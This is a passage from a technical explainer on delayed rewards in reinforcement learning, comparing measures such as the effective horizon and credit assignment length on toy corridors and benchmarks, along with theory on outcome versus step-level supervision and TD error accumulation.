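The credit assignment length c, the effective horizon H_eff and the information in the return can rank the same tasks differently. A fair comparison needs tasks that are otherwise as similar as possible, so the four corridors below all have ten pairs of doors and last exactly ten steps.

### Four corridors of the same length

In the *streak corridor*, the agent finds one coin behind each right-hand door until it first goes left, and nothing behind any door after that. In the *delayed streak corridor*, the clerk hands over the same total at the exit. The third is the jackpot corridor, and the fourth is the same corridor with a constant reward of one coin behind every door. Going right every time is the best policy in all four.

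| Corridor | c | Steps at which the first choice changes the reward | H_eff | Information about the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streak | 1 | 1 to 10 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Delayed streak | 10 | 10 only | 1 | 1 bit |
| Jackpot | 10 | 10 only | about 10 | 0.001 bit |
| Jackpot plus a constant | 10 | 10 only | about 10 | 0.001 bit |

The first two numerical columns assume that the agent follows the best policy after its first choice, and the last column assumes random play.

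In the streak corridor, an agent that goes left at the first door always earns nothing, and one that goes right always earns at least one coin. GORP therefore needs only one random rollout per door to tell which is better, so H_eff is 1 + log₂(1) = 1. The return also always shows which door the agent opened first. All of this still holds if the clerk pays at the exit.

By GORP's formula, the agent learns either streak corridor in 20 episodes and either jackpot corridor in about 10,000. As with the original and payday corridors, giving the reward at the exit raises c without changing the number of episodes in GORP's formula. Among the three corridors with a c of 10, however, that number differs by a factor of 500.

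A long-lasting effect does not make learning hard either. The first choice changes all ten rewards in the streak corridor and only one in the original corridor. Yet GORP needs only one rollout per door in the streak corridor, compared with six in the original, where random coins from the other doors add noise to the comparison. How long the effect lasts also depends on the policy. If the agent always goes right afterwards, going right at the first door adds one coin at each of the ten steps. Under random play, it adds one coin at the first step, but on average only half a coin at the second and about 0.002 coins at the tenth.

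The constant reward rightly changes none of the measures, but H_eff has to be calculated carefully. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a general upper bound on H_eff that depends on the size of the returns as well as the gaps between them. In the jackpot corridor, the extra coins raise this bound from 14.5 to 23.1, although GORP makes exactly the same choices. Laidlaw and colleagues used a tighter calculation in their experiments.

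The episode length is 10 in all four corridors, so it cannot explain any of the differences. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) similarly points out that, for language-model agents, going through a list can take many calls to a program and still be simple, while a hard problem may take only a few steps.

These corridors favour H_eff because they show how much experience GORP needs, and GORP is the algorithm that defines H_eff. Experiments are needed to show whether H_eff also predicts how much experience commonly used algorithms need.

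### Predicting the cost of learning in 155 tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several measures on their 155 benchmark tasks. Besides PPO, they ran DQN, the standard form of Q-learning with neural networks, with the same limit of five million steps per task. For each algorithm, they measured a task's difficulty by the number of steps before the agent first played perfectly, taking the median of five runs and keeping the better of two settings. PPO found the best policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

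They did not calculate c. The closest measure they tested was the *effective planning window*, W. This is the fewest steps an agent can plan ahead and still always choose correctly, if it plans perfectly over those steps and ignores all later rewards. It is essentially Laud and DeJong's reward horizon without the condition on noise.

In the four corridors, W equals c, but the two can differ. We calculate c by following each action with the same fixed policy, and W by following each action with whichever actions bring the most reward inside the window. A wrong action that leads to a short-term reward can therefore make W larger than c.

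The predicted number of training steps is T² × A^W for the window and T² × A^H_eff for the effective horizon. The table compares these predictions with the number of steps each algorithm actually needed on the tasks it solved. A rank correlation of 1 means that the predicted order of difficulty was exactly right. The typical error is the factor by which the median prediction was too high or too low.

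| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for T and A | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Number of states | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Random episodes needed to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10⁶ |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
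| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |
| Cost of the other algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

H_eff ranked the tasks by difficulty for each algorithm about as well as the number of steps the other algorithm needed. W also put them in roughly the right order, but its predictions were usually far too high. In the first 50 steps of Freeway, for example, W is 44, which gives a prediction of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ steps. The tighter calculation of H_eff gives 8.1 and a prediction of about 18 million steps, while the actual number was less than 1.5 million.

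The gap between the two measures was smaller for predicting whether an algorithm would succeed at all. With the best cut-off, H_eff correctly predicted the outcome for 86% of the tasks with either algorithm, while W did so for 75% with PPO and 85% with DQN. Always predicting success would have been correct for 61% with PPO and 75% with DQN.

The 155 tasks also amount to fewer than 155 independent tests. Eight of them are the opening of Breakout, cut off after different numbers of steps, and Freeway also appears eight times. Most of the Atari tasks are short, since each action lasts half a second and no episode has more than 200 actions. Laidlaw and colleagues could not calculate H_eff for full-length games of up to 27,000 steps, so they compared the algorithms directly. GORP did better than both PPO and DQN in two of seven games and better than one of them in another three.

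One clear failure was Pong limited to 30 steps, which took GORP over 80 million steps to learn but PPO and DQN fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a neural network can learn once how to hit the ball and then reuse that skill in every rally. GORP learns what to do at each step separately, so H_eff does not reflect this kind of generalisation.

### Predicting the effect of extra rewards

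The comparison between W and H_eff gave a different result when Laidlaw and colleagues changed the rewards. They made 77 versions of the 33 MiniGrid mazes with extra rewards for moving towards the goal, opening doors or picking up objects, chosen so that the best policy stayed the same. They used each measure to predict how much the extra rewards would change how hard the mazes were to learn.

For PPO, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.48 for H_eff and 0.20 for W. For DQN, it was 0.35 for H_eff and 0.70 for W.

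DQN may be more sensitive to delay because it is a TD method with one-step targets, so it needs many fewer updates when a reward comes soon after the action that earned it. PPO used a version of the λ-return with λ = 0.95. With the mazes' discount of 0.99, a prediction error 20 steps after an action still has a weight of about 0.29 in that action's update. A shorter delay therefore helps PPO less, and a measure that counts only the delay should predict its progress less well. If this is right, c might also predict the effect of extra rewards on DQN, because c is so close to W, but nobody has checked.

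I would not put much weight on this explanation yet, because over the full set of tasks H_eff predicted difficulty better than W for DQN too. The comparison also leaves out any maze that an algorithm solved only with or only without the extra rewards, and these may be the mazes where the rewards mattered most.

Both measures also exaggerated the changes. For DQN, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 12 with either measure, while predicting no change would have been off by a factor of 1.9. For PPO, the factors were 2.4 for H_eff, 2.1 for W and 1.3 for no change. The measures had some success in ranking the changes, but not in predicting their size.

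### Random environments and different observations

GORP has to return to the same state again and again, which is often impossible in a random environment. For such environments, Laidlaw and colleagues replaced H_eff, in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, with

stochastic effective horizon = smallest value over k of k + log_A(1/Δ_k²).

Δ_k is the smallest gap, in any state, between the scores of the best action and the next best. An action's score is the return from planning k steps, including the action itself, and then playing randomly. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and k must be large enough that the highest-scoring action is optimal in every state.

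This version is somewhat less precise. In both streak corridors, the smallest gap is one coin out of a possible ten, or 0.1, so the stochastic effective horizon is 1 + log₂(100), or about 7.6, compared with 10 in the jackpot corridor. The formula allows for far more noise than the streak corridors contain, so they look almost as hard as the jackpot corridor, although one rollout per door is enough to solve them. The difference is clearer with 20 doors, where the values are 9.6 and 20.

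To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues made the 155 tasks random by adding a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action. They also built SQIRL, an algorithm that explores randomly like GORP but trains a neural network to estimate returns, so it does not need to revisit the same state. PPO solved 96 of the tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. In the tasks that both algorithms in a pair solved, the rank correlation between the amounts of training they needed was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO, 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN, and 0.48 for PPO and DQN.

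SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved and none of the tasks that both failed. This suggests that the standard algorithms succeed in the same kinds of task as an algorithm that relies on random play and a little planning. But these results test SQIRL rather than the stochastic effective horizon, because the correlations only compare how many samples the algorithms need. Laidlaw and colleagues also searched for the best values of k and m in every task, which an ordinary user could not do without solving the task many times.

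How hard a task is to learn also depends on what the agent observes. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) gave agents the same underlying tasks either as a short list of numbers or as images. The form of the observations often affected DQN's performance more than the difficulty of the underlying task, and the researchers concluded that measures calculated from a table of states are poor predictors on their own. H_eff and W have the same limitation, as does c in a fully observed task. For a given maze, these measures have the same values whether the agent gets its coordinates or a picture, but the agent that gets the picture also has to learn what it shows.

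### The discount horizon is a setting of the learner

People often describe an agent with a discount of γ as having a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and with γ = 0.9 it is 10. This number is the sum of the discount weights over all steps, so with γ = 0.99, receiving one coin at every step forever is worth 100 coins.

This horizon describes how much the agent values later rewards, not when its actions affect them, so two agents can walk down the same corridor with horizons of 10 and 100. Rewards beyond the horizon can still affect the agent's choices. An agent with γ = 0.5 has a horizon of only 2, but with exact Q-values it would still choose the correct first door in the delayed streak corridor, where the coins arrive at the tenth step. A lower γ can also change which action looks best. Two coins ten steps later are worth 1.8 coins now with γ = 0.99 and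 0.7 with γ = 0.9, so an agent would prefer them to one coin now with γ = 0.99 but not with γ = 0.9.

A discount can be part of the task if the aim is to maximise a discounted return. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) therefore distinguishes the *evaluation horizon*, which the problem fixes, from the *planning horizon*, which the user chooses. It shows that an agent can do better with a planning horizon shorter than the evaluation horizon, even with unlimited computation.

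A γ close to 1 can cause overfitting when the agent knows the rewards but has to estimate from data where its actions lead. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters, so the same policy is best whatever the data (if there are no ties). With γ close to 1, different estimates can make different policies look best. For ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could look best, and with little data the agent may pick one that does so only by chance.

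Jiang and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting loss. With γ_eval for the discount of the task, γ for the agent's own discount and R for the largest possible reward, the loss is at most

(γ_eval − γ)R / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √[ln(2SAP/δ) / (2n)].

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, P the number of policies that could be best with discount γ, and n the number of samples of each action in each state. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, which shrinks as γ rises. The second is the loss from bad estimates, which grows with γ but shrinks with more data. The bound explains why the best γ should rise with the amount of data, but it is too loose to use for choosing γ. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90R, when no policy can be worth more than 100R.

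Their experiments showed the same pattern. They created 1,000 random tasks with ten states, two actions and γ_eval = 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 recorded episodes of ten steps each. On average, the best γ rose with the number of episodes but was still well below 0.99 with 50 episodes. They also varied how far ahead a search program looked in a planning benchmark called RockSample. The best depth increased as they raised the number of simulated episodes from 5,000 to 100,000, although the task stayed the same. *POMRL* (2022) also reports that the best γ rises with the number of samples.

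How much an agent loses by planning over a short horizon depends on the task. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies properties of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss when the agent has an accurate model. To know whether γ = 0.9 is safe, one still has to find out how far into the future the effects of actions reach.

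### Measuring how far an action reaches

In a simulator that can save and restore its state, one can measure this directly. GORP already does most of the work when it forces an action and then plays randomly to the end. To compare two actions in one state:

1. Save the state, including anything the agent remembers.
2. Choose the policy that the agent will follow afterwards.
3. Force the first action, let the agent continue to the end of the episode, and record the reward at every step. Repeat this many times from the saved state.
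4. Do the same with the second action.
5. For each number of steps n, average the total reward over the first n steps for each action, and subtract one average from the other.

The resulting curve shows how the difference between the actions changes with the number of steps. In the streak corridor under random play, the right door is ahead by 1 coin after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, and the lead levels off just below 2. In the delayed streak corridor, the difference is 0 for nine steps and then jumps to almost 2.

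The curve shows when the action first makes a difference, when it moves ahead of the other action, and when its effect ends. The curve's last point is the difference between the two Q-values. With only two actions, the point where the better one first moves ahead gives c for that state and policy. But c for a whole policy is the largest value across all the states it can reach, so a sample of states can't rule out a larger value in a state that wasn't sampled.

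Noise is the main difficulty. Suppose one action leads to success 50% of the time and the other 55%. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of continuations needed for each action is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² = 1,560.

That makes 3,120 continuations to compare two actions in one state. Telling 50% from 51% would require about 39,000 for each action. With too few continuations, a real effect can go undetected or seem to begin later than it does.

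Checking every step also makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of finding at least one difference by luck. The risk is smaller here because the totals after successive steps overlap, but a stricter threshold or a second test on new continuations is still worthwhile. Using the same random events for both actions can reduce the noise, if the simulator allows it.

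Exact computation avoids sampling noise, but it requires a list of every state the agent can reach. Laidlaw and colleagues used up to 128 processor threads and 500 gigabytes of memory. Calculating how hard a task was took from under a minute to about five days, sometimes much longer than the two to eight hours it generally took to train PPO or DQN on one. They left out any task with more than 100 million states, which excluded some Atari games even with episodes limited to ten steps.

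One can also estimate H_eff by sampling instead of listing every state. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) describes a simple estimator of this kind, used on 140 random tasks with 4 to 122 states. For larger deterministic tasks, one can run GORP and count the steps it needs. In the 155 tasks, this count had a rank correlation of 0.79 with PPO's sample complexity and 0.65 with DQN's, but getting it requires solving the task first.

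## Does delay by itself raise the amount of data needed

If each late reward is labeled with the step that earned it, the delay adds almost nothing to the amount of data an agent needs. Late rewards raise that amount mainly because they usually arrive as a single total. The statistical question is therefore how many more episodes a learner needs with *outcome supervision*, which gives one score for a whole episode, than with *process supervision*, which gives a separate score for each step.

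Theorems on this question give upper and lower bounds on the number of episodes needed to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. An upper bound is a number of episodes with which some algorithm finds such a policy with high probability. A lower bound is a number below which every algorithm fails on at least one task of a given kind. The bounds ignore computing time, so they describe what is possible with a given amount of data rather than how well common algorithms do.

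### Adding scores and multiplying them

Suppose a corridor has three cells, and the correct doors are left, left and right. The agent first goes right three times, then changes one choice at a time. Each correct door scores 1 and each wrong door 0. In one version of the task, the agent's reward is the sum of the three scores, and in another it is their product, which is 1 only if every door was correct.

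| Walk | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, right | 1 | 0 |
| left, right, right | 2 | 0 |
| right, left, right | 2 | 0 |
| right, right, left | 0 | 0 |

The agent can work out the correct walk from the sums. Changing the choice at either of the first two doors raised the sum, so going right was a mistake at both. Changing the choice at the third door lowered the sum, so the original choice there was correct. The products only rule out the four walks the agent tried, and any of the other four could still be correct.

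The payday total is a sum, so a correct door adds 1 to it whatever the agent does elsewhere. The jackpot is a product, so a correct door changes it only if all the other doors are correct too, which gets rarer as the number of doors grows.

### What the recorded episodes cover

Much of the theory concerns *offline* learning, in which the agent learns only from recorded episodes. The result then depends on *coverage*, which is how fully those episodes include what a good policy would do.

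To measure it, take a state and an action, and divide how often the good policy reaches that state and takes that action by how often the recorded policy does. The coverage coefficient C is the largest such ratio in the task. If a random agent recorded the payday corridor, the best policy goes right in every cell and the recordings do so half the time, so C is 2 for any number of doors. (The state here is just the cell number. The running total is unnecessary because we treat the coins as still belonging to their doors, with the clerk merely hiding them until the end.)

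The same ratio is far larger for entire episodes. One random walk in 1,024 goes right at all ten doors, so the coefficient is 1,024. With 50 doors, it is about 10¹⁵. Since an outcome score applies to an entire episode, learning from outcomes might seem to depend on this larger coefficient.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the smaller coefficient is enough. Their method turns outcome data into process data:

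1. Split the recorded episodes into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the reward function whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals (by least squares).
3. On the second half, fill in the missing step rewards with this function's estimates.
4. Run any offline algorithm that expects a reward at each step.

Let n be the number of recorded episodes and M the number of candidate reward functions, and suppose that no episode's total exceeds 1. With probability 1 − δ, the estimated rewards misjudge the value of any policy by at most a constant times

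T^(3/2) × √[C × ln(M/δ) / n].

For an error of ε, the learner therefore needs on the order of T³ × C × ln(M/δ) / ε² episodes. Going from 10 doors to 50 multiplies T³ by 125, while a bound based on entire episodes would grow by a factor of about 10¹². The logarithm can also grow with T. For example, if either door could be the better one in each cell, M is 2^T and ln M is proportional to T, but the total is still polynomial in T.

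The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. An estimate might be one coin too high at one step and one coin too low at another, so that the totals still fit. This is harmless if the estimate is one coin too high for both doors in cell 1 and one coin too low for both doors in cell 2, because every policy still gets the right value. But if the errors cancel only in the recorded episodes, a new policy could combine the same steps so that the errors no longer cancel.

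Jia and colleagues rule this out using the fact that, given the present state, the future does not depend on how the agent got there. Suppose many recorded episodes pass through the same state, but the error accumulated before it varies a lot between them. Later errors could not consistently cancel this variation, because the later steps do not depend on the route taken. The errors in the totals would then vary too, and the estimate would not have fitted those totals. So at nearly every commonly visited state, the accumulated error is close to a fixed number for that state, whichever route led there.

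A new policy visits the exceptional states at most C times as often as the recorded policy. In most episodes, it passes only through states where the accumulated error is nearly fixed, so the error in its total is small. The proof compares the two policies one step at a time, so it does not require the ratio for an entire episode. It also uses the recorded intermediate states, whereas Emadi's critical horizon considers only final outcomes.

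The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the recorded policy chooses its actions from the current state alone. A corridor with two cells shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose the recorded agent always repeated its first choice in the second cell, going right twice in half of its walks and left twice in the rest. Each door appears in half of the recordings, so C is 2. If going right earns one coin more than going left in cell 1 and one coin less in cell 2, both kinds of walk have the same total, and no number of them would show that going right and then left is best. Process supervision would show it after one walk of each kind.

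The bound from Jia and colleagues also has an advantage only when the state is reasonably compact. When a language model writes text, its state is usually everything written so far, so the last state contains the whole episode. Jia and colleagues point out that the two coverage coefficients are then essentially the same, which removes the advantage.

The basic method also needs the recordings to cover every policy the algorithm might choose, because it could otherwise pick one whose rewards the estimate greatly exaggerates. A more cautious version evaluates each policy using an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data, so it needs good coverage of only the best policy.

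### The price of a single total

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives more exact bounds on the amount of data needed. It assumes each step reward is between 0 and 1, so a total can be as large as T. Its algorithm needs on the order of T⁴ × C / ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic terms, and the paper proves that some tasks require at least on the order of T⁴/ε². If we rescale the totals to at most 1, as Jia and colleagues do, T⁴ becomes T², which is one factor of T less than in the earlier bound.

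For process supervision, Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of order T³/ε². They conclude that replacing the step rewards with one total multiplies the amount of data needed by T, and that this increase is due purely to lost information. Little else in the tasks used in their proof could explain it. Each task is a corridor with two doors per cell. Both doors lead to the next cell, but one has a slightly higher average reward. Random recordings of these tasks give a C of 2.

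However, the clerk in these corridors pays either T coins or nothing, with the odds set so that the average payment equals the true total. If an agent's ten doors are worth 6 coins in total, it gets 10 coins with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. This lottery adds a lot of noise that paying the exact total would not.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. To lose at most ε over T cells, a learner has to detect differences of about ε/T in each cell, which takes on the order of T² × variance / ε² episodes. The same episodes serve for all the cells. If each door pays either 0 or 1 coin, with nearly even odds, the result depends on what the learner sees:

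| Score | Variance of the score | Order of episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| A reward at each door | 1/4 | T²/ε² |
| The sum of those rewards | T/4 | T³/ε² |
| The lottery, T coins or nothing | T²/4 | T⁴/ε² |

In this corridor, adding up the rewards multiplies the data needed by T, and the lottery multiplies it by T again. The T³ that Ren and Xie cite for process supervision must come from harder tasks, so their single factor of T compares two different worst cases. Either way, the increase from seeing only the total is polynomial, and with 50 doors it is a factor of 50 or 2,500, before constants.

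A pass-or-fail score that requires every step to succeed is much worse. Ren and Xie keep the corridor and the random recordings, so C is still 2, but now the score is the product of the step scores. They proved that the expected loss, on a scale where a perfect policy earns 1, is at least

¼ × (1 − n × 2^(1−T))

for some choice of the correct doors. To get the loss below 1/8, a learner therefore needs more than 2^(T−2) episodes, which is 256 for ten doors and about 3 × 10¹⁴ for 50. With a score at every door, a single recorded episode would be enough, because a wrong door also shows that the other one is correct.

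Ren and Xie also measure how much a scoring rule obscures differences between step rewards. For two candidate reward functions, they divide the squared differences between the step rewards by the squared difference between the predicted outcomes, both averaged over the recordings. If the candidates disagree about which door is correct in one cell, the ratio is 1 when the clerk adds the scores. When he multiplies them, it is 2^(T−1), or 512 with ten doors, because the candidates predict different outcomes on only two of the 1,024 possible walks. For rules that combine the scores one step at a time and meet some further conditions, the learner needs only polynomially many episodes when such ratios stay small.

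### When the agent collects its own data

An agent that learns by interaction starts with no recordings, but it can seek out informative episodes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces C with the *coverability* of the task, the smallest coefficient that any single set of recordings could achieve for all policies at once. In the payday corridor, coverability is 2. If each episode's total reward is at most 1, the paper's algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to coverability × T³/ε², multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the candidate functions. This is about T times as many episodes as a comparable algorithm needs when it sees every reward.

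An agent that learns by acting can't always estimate the rewards first and then plan, as Jia and colleagues' method does with recorded data. In Chen and colleagues' two-step example, only the second choice matters. Under the true rewards, action A brings a total of 0.40 and action B 0.39. Under a false estimate of the rewards, the totals are 0.38 and 0.39. An agent that adopts the false estimate takes action B, receives 0.39 as predicted, and never discovers the error. Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by choosing the rewards and values together, favouring the most optimistic combination that still fits the data.

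Chen and colleagues also found tasks with a delay of only one step in which outcome supervision is exponentially harder. The agent has to find a hidden direction among a long list of directions in a space with d dimensions. Its first action names one of them. If x measures how close the guess is to the target (1 for a perfect match), the two average rewards are

first step: (1 + x + bonus)/3, second step: (1 − x)/3.

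The bonus is 1/3 for the correct direction and 0 for every other direction on the list. An agent that sees the first reward learns how close its guess was, and can home in on the target in a number of episodes that grows as d². The two x terms cancel in the total, so every wrong guess averages 2/3, however close it was, and the correct one averages 7/9. An agent that sees only the total therefore has to try the directions one by one, and the list grows exponentially with d. It can contain over 600 million directions when d is 100.

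This does not contradict the positive theorem, because the coverability of such a task equals the number of directions, which makes the polynomial bound exponential in d as well. With process supervision, the agent avoids this exponential growth by using the simple relation between guesses and rewards, which is hidden when the agent sees only the total. The loss of information would be the same if the second reward came a thousand steps later.

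### Are long episodes harder at all?

Researchers have also studied whether long episodes need more data even when the agent sees every reward. Longer tasks seem harder partly because of the scale of the rewards. If each step can bring up to 1 coin, a loss of 1 coin is the entire reward in a one-step task but a thousandth of the maximum in a thousand-step task. Requiring the same ε in both therefore makes the longer task harder by definition. A fairer comparison limits the total reward per episode to 1.

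Jiang and Agarwal, in *Open Problem* (2018), asked whether any dependence on T would remain without the assumptions that might hide it. They conjectured that, with S states and A actions, a learner needs at least on the order of S × A × T / ε² episodes. Zanette and Brunskill partly answered the question in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019), with a bound where T appears only in terms that matter less as the number of episodes grows. Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020. Their bound, of order S⁵A⁴/ε³, grows only with the logarithm of T, but their algorithm takes exponential time.

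Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found a fast algorithm with a much better bound. Apart from constants and logarithms, it needs

S × A / ε² + S² × A / ε

episodes. The first term is the minimum even for one-step tasks with the same numbers of states and actions. With 10 states, 2 actions and ε = 0.1, each term is 2,000, whether an episode lasts a hundred steps or a million. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) continued this work, but still described the exact number of episodes needed as an open question.

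The result assumes that actions have the same effects throughout the episode, so a longer episode gives the agent more chances to observe those effects. Zhang and colleagues note that if the effects can differ from step to step, an extra factor of √T in the total loss during learning is unavoidable, which corresponds to a factor of T in the number of episodes. The theorem also measures data in episodes rather than steps, so a million-step episode counts the same as a hundred-step one.

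Limiting the total to 1 still allows a single reward at the end, so the theorem covers sparse and delayed rewards. But the state must contain everything the reward depends on, and this can make S grow with T. In the corridor where only the first door counts, the agent must remember one choice, so each later cell has two possible states and S grows in proportion to T. In the jackpot corridor, an agent that can't tell whether it is still on track needs its whole list of choices as the state. That gives 1,023 states for 10 doors and over a million for 20. Laidlaw and colleagues used tasks of this kind for their exponential lower bounds, giving every sequence of actions its own state. Their results are therefore compatible with a bound that hardly depends on T.

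### Which assumptions decide the cost

Delay adds little to the amount of data needed when the outcome is a sum of rewards that each depend on one state and action, the learner records those states, and the data cover them well. Coverage depends on how one describes the task. If the state in the jackpot corridor is the full list of choices, the outcome is an ordinary sum with a single reward at the end, but the coverage coefficient for random data is 1,024. If the state is only the cell number, the coefficient is 2, but the outcome is a product. The amount of data needed is exponential under both descriptions, because of poor coverage in the first and the product in the second.

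A longer delay therefore does not always require much more data. Moving the payday clerk further away would not change the amount needed if the agent had no choices to make in the extra cells. Adding cells with choices makes the total noisier, which increases the amount of data needed polynomially. Even a two-step task can be practically impossible to learn if the total cancels out the useful part of each reward, and a jackpot task becomes practically impossible to learn when many choices all have to be correct.

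A method that uses only whole-episode returns, such as GORP, needs the same number of episodes wherever the rewards fall, because it never uses the information that early rewards provide. GORP's formula gives 120 episodes for both the original corridor and the payday corridor, although in the original, an agent that notes the coins behind each door needs only two.

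## What delay does to the learning algorithms in use

The algorithms people use can do far worse than the best ones possible in theory. TD learning is slow to pass a reward back to an early action, and errors build up on the way. Monte Carlo learning passes the reward back at once, but mixed with the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime.

### How slowly TD learning passes a reward back

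This example applies TD learning to the earlier corridor, where only the first door counts, with each one-step update closing a tenth of the gap between an estimate and its target. The table shows the agent's estimates for walks that began on the right. They all start at 0 and should be 20.

| Rewarded walks | Cell 10 | Cell 6 | First right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.0 | 0.03 | 0.000000002 |
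| 50 | 19.9 | 11.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 |

The reward reaches the first door's estimate on the tenth walk, but the effect is negligible at first because each of the ten updates passes on only a tenth of what it receives. The estimate takes about 100 walks to get halfway to 20.

With a step size of 1, ten walks would be enough, but each estimate would depend only on the latest outcome, which works badly when rewards are random. The usual way to average out randomness is to use a step size of 1/n on the nth visit, but this makes learning much slower. The first door's estimate then takes nearly 9,000 rewarded walks to get halfway, or nearly 200 million with twenty doors.

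In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) cite an earlier proof of this exponential slowdown. With a fixed step size and route, doubling the number of doors only about doubles the number of walks. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that the exponential slowdown returns when the agent's route varies at random. Eligibility traces help over short distances. With λ = 0.9, the first rewarded walk changes the first estimate 39% as much as the last when there are ten estimates, but only 0.003% as much when there are a hundred.

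Many agents store their experience and replay it, so they can make these updates without walking the corridor again. Passing the reward back slowly then requires more computing time rather than more data. But replay does not prevent errors from building up.

### How errors build up

Suppose a neural network estimates the ten values, and each estimate ends up 0.1 coins above its target. Cell 10 gets 20.1, which becomes the target for cell 9, so cell 9 gets 20.2, and so on back to the first door, which gets 21. Every estimate is within 0.1 coins of its neighbour, but the first is off by a whole coin. In the payday corridor, where the two first doors differ by one coin, an error this large could hide the better door. If the errors were random instead of all in one direction, they would partly cancel, and the first estimate would typically be off by about 0.3 coins.

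An agent with five-step targets has two links in this chain instead of ten, so the same error per link adds up to 0.2.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using a simulated combination lock. The lock has H states in a row and two actions. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the end, so c equals H in the first state. For locks of 256 to 4,096 states, they trained DQN on recorded data that covered the whole lock, once with one-step targets and once with 64-step targets. In the longest lock, the value of the first state depends on a chain of 4,096 one-step updates or 64 longer ones.

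Performance fell faster with length under one-step targets. Both versions had similar TD errors, which measure how well neighbouring estimates agree, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true Q-values. These errors also grew with distance from the end, as expected if they accumulate along the chain. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower-moving targets helped little or not at all.

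### A billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues then tried four much harder tasks with simulated robots. In one, a robot arm arranged eight cubes. In two others, it solved "Lights Out" puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, where pressing one button also changes others. In the fourth, a humanoid walked through a giant maze. The agents learned from recorded behaviour, so they did not have to find rewards by trial and error. They also received exact positions instead of images, and the tests used only kinds of goals that were present in the data.

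The datasets ranged from 1 million to 1 billion steps, up to a thousand times the usual size. Even with the largest, none of four standard methods (three forms of reinforcement learning and one of imitation) solved all four tasks. All four failed completely on the eight-cube task, and on the other tasks success rates often stopped rising well below 100%.

For one of the methods, SAC+BC, Park and colleagues tried nine kinds of change:

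- They made the network up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters and eight days of training.
- They switched to Transformers, and separately to a more flexible kind of policy.
- They averaged over ten value networks instead of two, and added regularisation.
- They changed the learning rate, the speed at which the targets move and the batch size.
- They trained for five times as long.

Several of these helped in the humanoid maze, but none helped substantially across all the tasks. The standard methods generally did improve with more data on tasks with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the programs and the type of data were not the problem.

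Two changes worked better. Using n-step targets in SAC+BC, with the same network, substantially improved its results on many of the tasks. Splitting the policy into two levels, one that picks a nearby subgoal and one that chooses the movements to reach it, helped on a different set of tasks. It even raised the imitation method's success rate with the eight cubes above zero.

The imitation method does not estimate values, so smaller errors in value estimates cannot be the reason it improved. Park and colleagues explain the improvement by a separate difficulty. Even with perfect values, a policy has to represent the best movement for every combination of situation and distant goal, and this relationship gets more complicated as the goals get further away.

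Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. It samples several subgoals like those in the recorded data, uses a value estimate trained with n-step targets to pick the best, and imitates the recorded movements that lead there. Only SHARSA and a variant of it had more than trivial success on all four tasks, and no method mastered all four. An n-step target includes whatever the recorded agent did during those n steps, so it works well only if that behaviour was nearly optimal over short stretches.

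### Distant goals as training examples

In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) found another problem caused by distant goals. Agents like those of Park and colleagues usually learn by *hindsight relabelling*, in which the training program takes a recorded action, picks a state the agent reached later, and treats that state as the action's goal.

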